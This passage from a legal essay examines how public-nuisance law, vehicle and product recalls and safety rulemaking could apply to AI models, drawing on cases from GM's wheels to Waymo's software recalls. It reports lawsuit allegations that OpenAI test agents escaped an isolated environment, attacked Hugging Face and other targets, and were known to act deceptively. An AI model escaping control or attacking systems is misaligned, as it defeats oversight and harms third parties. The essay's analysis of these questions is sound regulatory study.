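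Courts commonly decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing its gravity against the social value of the conduct that causes it. They can consider how long the interference lasts, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to prevent. This balancing is similar to the Hand formula, but it starts with the burden on the public, so even a carefully run factory can be a nuisance.

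Historically, courts could only order a defendant to stop the conduct or to abate (remove) the nuisance, according to IADC's *History of Public Nuisance*. A factory that had contaminated a town's water might have to clean it up. Modern courts sometimes order companies to pay into a fund for this work. The money is meant to end a continuing danger, while damages compensate people for past harm.

Judges weigh costs again when they choose a remedy. In 1970 New York's highest court found that dust and vibration from a cement plant were a private nuisance to its neighbors. Closing the plant would have cost far more than the harm to the neighbors, so the court let it stay open if it paid them permanent damages. An AI developer could make the same argument against a shutdown order.

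### Lead paint and opioids

Since the 1990s, governments have tried to apply public nuisance law to products. Their clearest victory in court was over lead paint in California. An appeals court held in 2017 that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting the paint for use inside homes despite knowing it would harm children. Under an earlier appellate decision in the same litigation, merely selling a defective product or failing to warn about it would not have been enough.

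The trial court had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to deal with lead paint in ten cities and counties. Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017) explains that the appeals court upheld the nuisance finding even though no law had declared indoor lead paint illegal. But the appeals court found too little evidence that the companies' promotions had affected homes built after 1950, and ordered the trial court to reduce the fund. The state's highest court declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to EDF's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017). In 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

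Zeman (2017) noted in *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* that the decision departed from the rulings of appeals courts in every other state that had considered the issue.

Oklahoma's opioid case shows how the same approach can fail. In 2019 a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million to help abate the state's opioid crisis. Oklahoma's highest court reversed that decision in 2021. It held that public nuisance did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful drug, partly because the company could not control the drug after selling it. *Taming the Litigation Monster* (2022), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, quotes with approval the court's worry that sugar manufacturers might be sued next over obesity.

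Critics fear that public nuisance will become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort", a line quoted in Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024). For example, a government could use a nuisance claim to avoid proving a product defect. But California judges have been more receptive to these claims than most judges. In the decision Debevoise describes, a federal judge in California let school districts and local governments continue with some nuisance claims over social media addiction. The lead paint decision also makes California a promising place to bring a nuisance case against an AI company.

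### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed such a case on November 16, 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

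California Attorney General Bonta brought two claims in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first uses section 3494 of the state's Civil Code, which lets authorized public officials sue to abate a public nuisance. The second uses the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This law also covers OpenAI's public statements, including its assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight.

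The state's theory depends on foreseeability. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that an AI system unexpectedly went rogue. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed safeguards it uses in public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

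In one respect, this is a more traditional nuisance case than those over paint and opioids. Johnson & Johnson could say it lost control of its drugs when it sold them, but OpenAI was running the agents itself. The accusation is closer to one against a factory whose chemicals escaped into a river.

The state may have more trouble identifying the public right. An attack on Hugging Face looks like a private wrong against one company and its customers. Bonta replies that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases, and that the company's testing threatens any internet-connected computer. He argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A court would have to accept that people share a right to use the internet without this danger, much as they share a right to use a road.

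Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance and end the alleged unlawful practices. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. The total penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two entities would owe a combined $400,000. If each of a million misled customers counted as one, they would owe a combined $5 billion.

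The state is not asking the court to end AI development, which it says could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth. This makes its case easier because the judge can weigh the danger against the cost of better isolation and monitoring, without deciding whether frontier AI as a whole is worth having.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The fact that other companies have the same problem would not excuse OpenAI, just as common practice did not excuse the tug owner who had no radios. But it supports OpenAI's argument that the whole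 industry needs safety standards, which a judgment against one company would not provide.

### Asking a court to stop development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court, seeking a much broader order. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance.

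Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent such harm.

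The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, but a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the conduct. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, which could be enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue a health insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. But the spending has to be separate from the cost of the lawsuit, and the nonprofits must connect it to each company.

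The nonprofits also have to show that the harm is likely enough for a court to act before it happens. Courts usually refuse to stop a nuisance that is merely possible. But in 1981, the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste landfill and requiring its owner to dig up the waste, because serious harm was highly probable. A concurring judge would have accepted a lower probability when the potential harm was severe. The nonprofits could apply the same reasoning to AI.

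Amodei's estimate is a personal judgment about the future of AI in general, so no judge could use it to work out how much danger one company's next model adds. The attacks that have already happened are easier to prove, but they support stricter testing more strongly than a complete halt. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reports that lawyers were skeptical about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

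Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to write the order, because letting the companies resume work would require the judge to decide which models count as new and what evidence of safety is enough. California courts can decline an unfair competition claim if it would require them to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. An order against five companies would also leave their competitors free to continue, so the risk might fall by less than the nonprofits hope.

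State governments are asking for narrower restrictions. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The eight states suing over chatbot harms want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge could verify outside oversight much more easily than alignment with human values.

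Companies can also face a lawsuit for slowing down together. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow development (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). All four are also defendants in the nonprofits' case, and if they settled it by promising to slow down together, the users could have another agreement to challenge.

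## When a regulator can force a recall

The nonprofits suing in California want a judge to stop a whole industry, while a recall usually targets one faulty product. American regulators have been able to demand action on dangerous cars since 1966, and judges have had to decide how many failures justify such a demand.

To order a recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency responsible for vehicle safety, must find that a vehicle has a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the government must prove both in federal court, which considers the evidence afresh. The statute defines "defect" circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Judges worked out a more useful meaning in three cases against General Motors.

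### Broken wheels

In the early 1960s, GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel, and some of the wheels broke. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. It offered free replacements to owners who had fitted campers or other special bodies, but it would not tell the owners of roughly 150,000 trucks without them that their wheels were defective.

The government went to court with sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have complained would have produced 707 statements reporting 1,503 failures. The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM argued that only failures that occurred within the load limits in its owner's manual should count.

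Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, rejected both positions and held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". He counted any abuse the maker should expect as normal operation. GM expected some abuse, since its lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

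A "significant" number of failures is any number that is more than trivial. A court considers how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how much safety depends on the part. Even the projected 1,503 failures amounted to only about one for every 540 wheels sold. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to explain why the part failed. The maker can then try to prove that owners abused the part in ways nobody could foresee, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds. Ordinary wear, as in an old tire, does not count as a defect.

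GM still got a trial on the overloading question, because some of the government's own witnesses had carried very heavy loads. But Leventhal warned that the government might well win that trial. A plate on every truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, more than the truck could safely weigh with these wheels.

### A danger with no recorded injuries

The *Pitman Arms* case was about risk. A pitman arm links the steering wheel to the front wheels, and on Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960 it could snap without warning. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, compared with about 4,500 for the previous two and 4,400 for the next two. On appeal, GM no longer disputed the defect but argued that the arms broke only during parking and other slow maneuvers, when losing the steering was not dangerous.

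GM's expert forecast that about 250 more steering arms would break among the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road. He expected these failures to cause two injuries, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death. Nobody had documented an injury in 15 years, and the trial judge ruled for GM.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). It held that three undisputed facts together proved an unreasonable risk: replacement sales were six times the usual level, arms had broken while people were driving, and a driver loses control when the arm breaks.

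Leventhal, dissenting in part, would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless. He described unreasonable risk as a "commonsense" balance between safety benefits and economic costs. An occasional lemon is part of the ordinary danger of driving, he wrote, because eliminating them all would make cars too expensive. A fault that runs through a whole model is not part of that ordinary danger. The D.C. Circuit also took a commonsense approach to "unreasonable" in a case about GM carburetors the same year.

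Even Leventhal found GM's forecast unconvincing. It relied on two minor accidents among 64 confirmed failures, although the sales figures suggested thousands of failures. GM had also left out 19 accidents because it could not confirm that a broken arm was involved.

Leventhal and the majority would have agreed about a new car. He wrote that proof of such a defect early in a car's life would be enough, "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". They disagreed about old cars with a long record. By the time of the trial, these Cadillacs had been driven 96 percent of their expected mileage, so GM's forecast covered only the danger that remained. If such a forecast could defeat a recall, a company could benefit by delaying until most of its cars had been scrapped.

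### Complaints without a broken part

The government lost its case over GM's 1980 X-cars, a line of front-wheel-drive models, even though they drew far more complaints. NHTSA claimed to have more than 4,000 complaints that the rear wheels locked too early under braking and made the car spin or fishtail. Twelve experienced drivers testified that they had each skidded more than once in a way they had never experienced in another car. Company documents showed that GM executives had heard about an unresolved problem with the rear brakes four months before the first X-car went on sale.

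A broken wheel is itself evidence of a defect, but any car can skid on a wet road, on worn tires or when the driver brakes too hard. The government therefore had to prove that X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have. Starr (1988), in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, agreed with the trial judge that drivers could not tell from behind the wheel whether a sound car would also have skidded.

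GM's stronger evidence came from tests. The two sides examined 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, and the X-cars braked at least as well as their competitors. No test revealed a mechanical cause or reproduced the skids drivers had described.

GM could also explain the number of complaints. In January 1983, NHTSA had given television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. More reports arrived in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, there had been 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still in dispute, or one for every 4,900. That was similar to the rate for cars that NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

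Jackson (1987), in *United States v. General Motors Corp*, had also ruled that the risk was reasonable even if the brakes were defective. X-cars had no more accidents than other cars, and he thought a repair would make the front wheels lock earlier, so the cars would take longer to stop. The government replied that a rare fault would not show up in overall accident figures, because drivers cause most crashes. This objection is strong, but it could not win the case because the government had not proved that the fault existed.

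Starr left open the possibility of proving a defect from complaints alone, and he did not always require an engineering explanation. But a recall is harder to force when the user's behavior may be part of the cause. NHTSA had once received over 23,000 reports of Ford transmissions slipping from park into reverse, but settled without a recall because it doubted it could prove a defect. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that NHTSA had closed one investigation after losing an appeal (probably the X-car case) and three others because they were similar to it.

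### What counts as a substantial product hazard

The CPSC has a similar power over household goods. *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, an early article in the *Indiana Law Review*, explains that the agency classes risks as unreasonable, imminent or substantial. The agency's mower rule dealt with an unreasonable risk. To order a recall, the agency must usually find a "substantial product hazard", a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public.

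The agency first determines whether the product has a defect. Under 16 CFR 1115.4, it considers how useful and necessary the product is, what injuries it can cause and to whom, how obvious the danger is, whether warnings help, and whether misuse is foreseeable. The regulation gives the example of a knife, whose sharp blade can cause serious injury but is not a defect because a blunt knife would be useless.

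Under 16 CFR 1115.12, the agency then decides whether the defect creates a substantial risk. It looks at the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, and how serious and likely the injuries are. Even one defective product can be enough if the possible injury is serious.

Companies must report a possible hazard well before the agency could prove the grounds for a recall. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer has 24 hours to report after obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If the information is unclear, the company normally has up to ten working days to investigate. Reporting is not an admission that the product is dangerous.

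If a company then refuses to recall the product, the CPSC has to hold a formal hearing, which can take years. Zen Magnets sold sets of tiny, powerful magnetic balls as a desk toy. If a child swallows two or more, they can pull together through the walls of the intestine and tear holes in it. The CPSC began a case against the company in 2012. In 2016 an administrative law judge largely sided with Zen, finding that the magnets were not defective if sold with proper warnings and age limits.

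The commissioners overruled the judge in 2017. They thought it foreseeable that children would get hold of the magnets, and that a warning on the box would do little once the magnets were taken out. In 2018 a federal court set their order aside because one commissioner's earlier public remarks suggested he had prejudged the case. An appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2020. Zen announced a recall of about ten million magnets in 2021, nine years after the case began.

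### Tests that do not start with a defect

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall of a medical device if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to someone's health. It doesn't have to prove a defect. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. It must then offer the company a hearing before it can order a recall. It may not remove devices from hospitals if doing so would endanger patients more than leaving the devices in place. In practice, companies start nearly all device recalls themselves.

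The phrase "reasonable probability" sets no numerical threshold, but European officials do use numbers when they assess consumer products. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, an official imagines how someone could get hurt, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose one hammer in 10 has a brittle head, one brittle head in 100 breaks during the hammer's life, and a fragment hits the user's eye in one break out of 50. Each hammer then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing an eye injury.

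The guidelines have eight probability bands, from more than 50 percent to less than one in a million, and four levels of injury. If the injury could be fatal, the risk is "serious" above 1 in 10,000, "high" above 1 in 100,000 and "medium" above one in a million. If the injury needs only first aid, the risk is "high" rather than "serious" even when the probability is above 50 percent.

If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else will remove the danger, EU authorities must have it withdrawn or recalled. They may not call a risk serious merely because a safer product is available, so the test differs from the American one, which is based on whether there was a reasonable alternative design.

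The matrix is more precise than the evidence behind it. If the official's estimate of how often a brittle hammer head breaks is wrong by a factor of ten, the result shifts by a whole band. The matrix also uses the probability per product, so a company that sells 100 million hammers gets the same rating as one that sells a thousand.

### Recalls of driving software

In September 2016, NHTSA issued guidance confirming that its recall powers cover automated driving technology, including software. If the software poses an unreasonable risk, the agency does not have to wait for a crash to use those powers. The guidance also applies the reasoning about overloaded trucks to inattentive drivers. If a system lets drivers stop watching the road but may suddenly require them to take over, its maker has to plan for drivers who are not ready.

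The main recalls since then show how much the number of events can vary.

| Company and date | What the software did | Known events | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | Pulled over after a crash while a pedestrian was under the car | 1 | 950 | Software update |
| Tesla, December 2023 | Did too little to keep drivers attentive | At least 467 crashes | About 2 million | Software update with more driver alerts |
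| Waymo, December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 12 citations | 3,067 | Software update |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 | 3,871 | Software update |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | None yet; no freeway driving |

A single crash was enough for a recall at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise estimated that without an update, similar crashes might cause a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there was little chance to see whether the update worked.

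Tesla's recall dealt with the weakness at issue in *Benavides*. In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate. Updated cars were still crashing, and drivers had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation, into about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of Full Self-Driving software breaking traffic laws.

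Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, often fixes its software before it files a recall. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covered 1,212 vehicles, but the defect was in software that predated a November 2024 release. A recall like this mostly creates a public record of the problem, which lets others check whether the fix worked.

The school-bus recall shows why they should check. A Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behavior to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17, and reported no collisions.

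A week later, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had fixed the problem. The agency's email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo said its updates had meaningfully improved the cars' behavior (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

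The freeway patch also failed to fix the problem it targeted. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into construction lanes near San Francisco on May 18. The software had failed to recognize the construction zones or had prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, installed an update in June and began returning to freeways on June 25.

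Eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three did on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of these events caused a collision or an injury. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled the fleet without a permanent fix.

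The update may still have helped. Waymo's July report lists 13 events over 38 days, and the later 11 took place over 40 days, when the fleet was larger. But the cars did not have unrestricted freeway access for all of the earlier period. The recall reports also do not give the freeway miles driven in either period, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether the rate per freeway mile fell.

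Restricting where a car may drive is a cruder remedy than a patch but much easier to verify. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles over a fault that could send them onto flooded roads. Waymo limited its cars' operation while it worked on a fix. The company acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

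Waymo could not easily use GM's defense from the X-car case, because it has no driver to blame and its cars' sensors record what happened. As with the Pinto, a good overall record would not rule out a defect, even if Waymo is right that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. California could change Waymo's permit without winning a recall case, because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate.

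### What it would mean to recall a model

No US agency has clear power to recall a general-purpose AI model. NHTSA's authority covers vehicles and their equipment, the FDA's covers medical devices, and it is uncertain whether the CPSC could treat a chatbot as a consumer product. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Some US bills would give officials shutdown powers.

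Any regulator with this power would need to decide what counts as a failure. A reply that encourages suicide is like a broken wheel. A delusion that deepens over months of conversation is more like a skid, because the user helps to shape it, as a driver contributes to a skid. To investigate these delusions, the regulator could follow the X-car tests by running the same conversations on the model and its competitors. Counting complaints would be less reliable, because news of a lawsuit could prompt thousands of them, as the film of the spinning car did.

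An AI agent's failure could be an escape from a test environment, as in California's case against OpenAI. Under the reasoning in *Pitman Arms*, a sudden loss of control could be enough for a recall even if nobody had been hurt. A developer could reply that some escapes were trivial, and a regulator following Leventhal would let the developer try to prove it.

The regulator would also need to compare the number of failures with some measure of exposure. Every user of a hosted model normally gets the same weights, so a fault in them affects every copy. Waymo's recall reports similarly list the defect as present in 100 percent of the vehicles. But counting copies is a poor way to measure exposure, and counting conversations or completed tasks would be better.

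Suppose people have 500 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 50 million contributes to a death. That would be 10 deaths a day, or 3,650 a year. A person who has 1,000 conversations a year would face a risk of 1 in 50,000. If the product's life is one year, this risk is "high" but not "serious" on the European matrix. An American court would be unlikely to dismiss 3,650 deaths as a trivial number of failures, but the government would still have to prove that the model caused them.

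The remedy for a hosted model is relatively simple because the developer controls the servers, as Waymo controls its cars, and can install a patch without asking users to do anything. It could also turn off the feature causing the problem, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways, or return to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Other companies may have built products on the model, so the developer would have to warn them that its behavior was about to change. If hospitals depended on the model, the regulator should also consider, as the FDA does, whether removing it would do more harm than leaving it running.

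A regulator should not accept a patch just because the developer has installed it, since a patch can introduce new faults. The school-bus fault came from an ordinary software release. The regulator could require the developer to repeat the tests that revealed the original fault, check for new faults and report the failure rate for several months.

A model with downloadable weights is much harder to recall. The developer can remove the files from its website, publish a safer version and ask hosting companies to switch. But it cannot change or delete copies people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. Some of them may also have modified the model and shared their own versions.

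Car recalls depend on owners too, but owners usually want a safe car. A Senate report that Leventhal cited found that about 75 percent responded when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6 percent in one case where GM would not pay. A person using a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses to help, even if it is free. A recall order could reach many ordinary users through the companies that host the model, but it would have little effect on people running private copies. To keep a dangerous model from those people, a regulator would have to act before the developer released the weights.

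## What an agency must prove to ban or restrict a product

Safety rules, like recall orders, can be challenged in court. Anyone who can show that a rule harms them can ask a federal appeals court to strike it down. The judges check that the agency made every finding its statute requires and had enough evidence for each, not whether they would have written the same rule.

Many of the leading cases come from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that now covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It upheld most of the CPSC's mower rule but rejected parts of a standard for swimming pool slides, a ban on foam insulation and a ban on asbestos.

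### The findings behind a safety rule

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the CPSC must describe how serious a risk is, how many products its rule would cover, how much the public needs them, and how the rule would affect their price, usefulness and availability. It must also look for ways to achieve the same safety with less disruption to business. It can issue the rule only if it concludes that it is in the public interest and "reasonably necessary" to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury.

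Since 1981, Congress has also required the agency to find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. If companies already follow a voluntary standard, the agency must explain why that standard is not enough. To ban a product, it must find that no feasible safety standard would protect the public.

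To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, courts use a balancing test much like the Hand formula, except that the burden is the harm the rule would do to manufacturers and consumers. That harm includes higher prices, less useful products, and products that are no longer sold.

The agency needs "substantial evidence" for its findings, which is a stricter test than courts apply to most federal rules. Each requirement in a rule must meet this test separately, so a court can strike down a warning label requirement and leave the rest of the rule in place.

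### A one-in-ten-million injury

The CPSC's first standard under the Act covered swimming pool slides. An adult who goes down a slide headfirst can flip on entering the water and hit the bottom with the head instead of the arms, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corp. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978). The agency found 11 cases of paralysis in six years, when about 350,000 slides were in use. Industry figures put a slider's risk at about one in 10 million, lower than an average person's risk of being killed by lightning. The 11 cases amount to roughly one a year for every 190,000 slides, so the risk looks larger when measured per slide than per slider.

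The agency lost because it had little evidence that its remedies would work, not because the court considered the risk too small. The court said paralysis was so terrible that almost any rule that would actually reduce it could be justified.

The CPSC had rewritten the industry's proposed warning signs and never tested the new version. A member of the industry's committee had tested the earlier signs for two days. He reported that few people did more than glance at them, and he doubted that people understood the warning about sliding headfirst. The new signs mentioned paralysis without saying how rare it was, which might have frightened buyers away. The agency's staff predicted in a report that the standard would cost the industry 20 percent of its sales over six years, but the agency released the report only after the public comment period had closed.

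The agency also wanted large slides placed in deeper water, where users are less likely to hit the bottom but small children are more likely to drown. It relied on a chain across the ladder to keep children off. The only test of the chain was one the industry's consultant had run in his backyard with his neighbors' children. If the chain did not work, the rule could have saved some adults from paralysis but caused some children to drown. The court set aside the requirements for signs, the chain and installation instructions, but left the slide's construction requirements in force.

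Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought his colleagues were asking too much of the agency. He argued that an agency needs little evidence to conclude that a warning will help some first-time sliders, and that it only has to reduce a risk, not eliminate it. He thought the sign requirement failed because the agency had no reliable evidence of what the signs would cost. His reading of the evidence seems better, although a proper test of the signs would have been cheap and might have satisfied everyone.

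### What a safer mower was worth

Two years later, the CPSC had much better figures for its mower rule. It estimated that the rule would add $35 to the price of a mower, or $4.40 for each year of an eight-year life. Blade injuries were costing $253 million a year across 40 million mowers, or about $6.35 per mower. The agency expected the rule to prevent 83 percent of that cost, saving $5.30. The owner of a safer mower would thus save a net 90 cents a year, even without counting pain and suffering.

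The manufacturers replied that people replace only an eighth of their mowers each year, so after one year the rule would save only 70 cents per mower at a cost of $4.40. Gee pointed out that only people who buy a new mower pay the $4.40, and they get the full $5.30 of protection. The manufacturers had mistakenly averaged the savings over all mowers but counted the cost only for new ones.

The ninety-cent margin is narrow and would disappear if the rule prevented 69 percent of injury costs instead of 83 percent, unless the agency also put a value on pain. The court did not require the agency to do that, because the rule's benefits exceeded its costs without it.

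The court also relaxed its demand for injury data when it reviewed the CPSC's strength test for the new foot shields. The manufacturers objected that weak shields had hurt few people. Gee held that once the agency had proved that mowers need shields, it could require shields that stay on without first counting the injuries that occur when shields fall off.

### From 240 rats to a ban on insulation

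In 1982 the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. Residents complained of headaches, coughs and sore eyes, and a laboratory study suggested that the gas might cause cancer.

In that study, 240 rats breathed air containing an average of 14.3 parts per million of formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 had nasal cancer. The agency also had measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, where formaldehyde averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 in homes without the foam. The rats' air contained about 180 times as much formaldehyde as the air in a typical insulated home. The agency used a computer model to extrapolate from the rats to people in insulated homes, and predicted that living in one for nine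 years would raise a person's risk of cancer by between zero and 51 in a million.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit rejected the estimate because of the data behind it. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 belonged to people who had complained, and the agency had never measured a random sample. It had also relied on a single rat study, although 11 studies of about 10,000 exposed workers had found no significant increase in cancer. The judges accepted that those studies could easily have missed the danger. A risk of 51 in a million would produce about half an extra case among 10,000 workers. But the judges held that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required."

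The court also rejected the evidence on irritation. It agreed that the complaints identified a real problem but found that they did not show how likely a resident was to become ill. An expert panel had estimated that somewhat less than 20 percent of people might react to formaldehyde at 0.25 parts per million. The judges called this estimate "worth exactly nothing" because the panel did not say how badly people would react and the level was about three times the average in insulated homes.

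The criticism of the home measurements is convincing, but the criticism of the rat study is weaker. Cancer studies often use about 50 males and 50 females at each dose, so 240 rats was a large group. The court said that 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the prediction drastically. But a change of that size would have moved the share of rats with cancer only from 43 percent to 51 or 35 percent, a small difference beside the 180-fold gap in exposure. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing factual and legal errors, but the ban was never reinstated. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, though that does not settle how dangerous the foam was.

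Another court was more willing to accept animal data. It upheld the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) workplace limit on ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson*. Relying on the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision, the court allowed OSHA to make assumptions that risked overprotecting workers if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA and the CPSC work under different statutes, but both had to extrapolate from animals, and the judges' tolerance for uncertainty probably mattered as much as the statute.

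### How AI test data would compare

A regulator restricting an AI model could face both problems from the insulation case. Testers often push a model far harder than ordinary users do, much as the laboratory gave rats a heavy dose. Reports of harm come mainly from people who have had a bad experience, as the home measurements did.

If testers get a model to give dangerous chemistry instructions in 12 of 240 determined attempts, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 3 and 9 percent. That rate alone is a poor guide to how many people will get hurt, which also depends on how many users try, how many could follow the instructions, and how many would have found them elsewhere. A court following *Gulf South* would expect at least a rough estimate of the risk of injury. One following *Aqua Slide* would also want evidence that the proposed safeguard works. If the potential harm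 were catastrophic, the regulator could act on a lower probability, but it would still need evidence that the safeguard works.

The regulator would have some advantages over the CPSC. Repeating a test on an AI model thousands of times is much easier than repeating a two-year study of rats. With access to a developer's records, it could examine a random sample of conversations instead of relying on complaints. Once it had proved that a risk was real, it could cite Gee's reasoning about mower shields to support requiring filters that users cannot easily disable, even if no one had yet been hurt because of a broken filter.

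### The price of an asbestos ban

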